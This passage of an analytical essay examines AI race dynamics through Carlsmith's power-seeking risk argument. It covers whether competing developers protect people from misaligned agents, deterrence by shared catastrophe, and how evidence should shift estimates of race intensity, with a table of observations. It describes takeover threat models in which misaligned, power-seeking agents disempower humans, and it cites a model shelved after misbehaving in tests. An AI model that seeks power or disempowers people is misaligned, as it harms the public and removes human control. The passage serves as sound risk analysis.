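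Carlsmith replies to this kind of argument that having many powerful actors protects people only if they, together with the AI systems they can control, remain competitive with the systems they can't. No single human rules the world, he notes, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a group. If misaligned agents control most research and economic growth, it may not matter to people that the agents are rivals.

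The argument is strongest where developers use different methods, so that one firm's safe agents can help contain another's dangerous ones. A race weakens this protection if it leads every firm to copy the fastest method, because their agents are then more likely to share faults. Spreading power among several developers also doesn't require a race. Firms that kept to a common pace would provide the same protection and have more time for alignment research.

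Competitors might also hold back because a disaster would ruin them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this fear can keep two firms at a safe pace if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. Carlsmith also sees some reason for hope here, because the people who deploy a catastrophic agent, and their families, might suffer at once, whereas the people who decide to emit carbon rarely suffer much from their own emissions.

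But each deployment may add only a little to the danger, so its developer may feel that holding back would achieve nothing. And Carlsmith observes that people have often knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, victory in war or scientific discovery. Fear of disaster gives little protection to people whose rivals keep racing. It works best as a reason for rivals to agree on a slower pace. Such an agreement makes the race less intense, so the lower values in the table apply.

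### What should change an estimate of race intensity

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, sent his reviewers *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough probabilities because even these are more useful than words like "plausible". Race intensity should also be estimated with rough probabilities. An observation should raise the probability of a strong race only if it would be more likely in a strong race than in a weak one.

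Suppose again that a strong race and a weak race are equally likely, so that the total chance of catastrophe is 7.1%. Evidence that is twice as likely in a strong race raises the chance of a strong race to 67% and the total to 9.1%. Evidence that is three times as likely in a weak race lowers the chance of a strong race to 25% and the total to 4.2%. Frequent launches and rapid progress should change these estimates little, because a popular new technology would produce both even if nobody took extra risks. The next table lists more informative observations.

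| Premise | Suggests a strong race | Suggests a weak race |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Customers abandon agents that wait for human approval | Customers pay extra for agents that wait |
| Alignment difficulty | Firms move staff and computing power out of safety research when a rival launches a model | Safety budgets stay the same whatever rivals launch |
| Power-seeking | A firm releases an agent despite signs of power-seeking, and its internal documents cite a rival | A firm holds back a profitable agent that passed every test, while rivals sell similar ones |
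| Disempowerment | A firm puts a withdrawn agent back in use before fixing it, because customers are leaving | Firms withdraw their own agents when a rival's fails, in case they share the fault |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't quite belong in the right-hand column, because that model had already misbehaved in tests. Anthropic's move of more than 100 employees to safety and security work comes closer, since the company said no incident had prompted the accompanying delay. It would be stronger evidence if the staff were still doing that work after a rival had taken the lead.

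Because one cause affects all four premises, evidence about any row of the table is also relevant to the others. If a firm puts a faulty agent back in use to keep its customers, that is a reason to be less confident that it tested its next agent properly. However, several stories from the same few employees about one hurried launch should count as roughly one observation, even if they seem to concern different premises.
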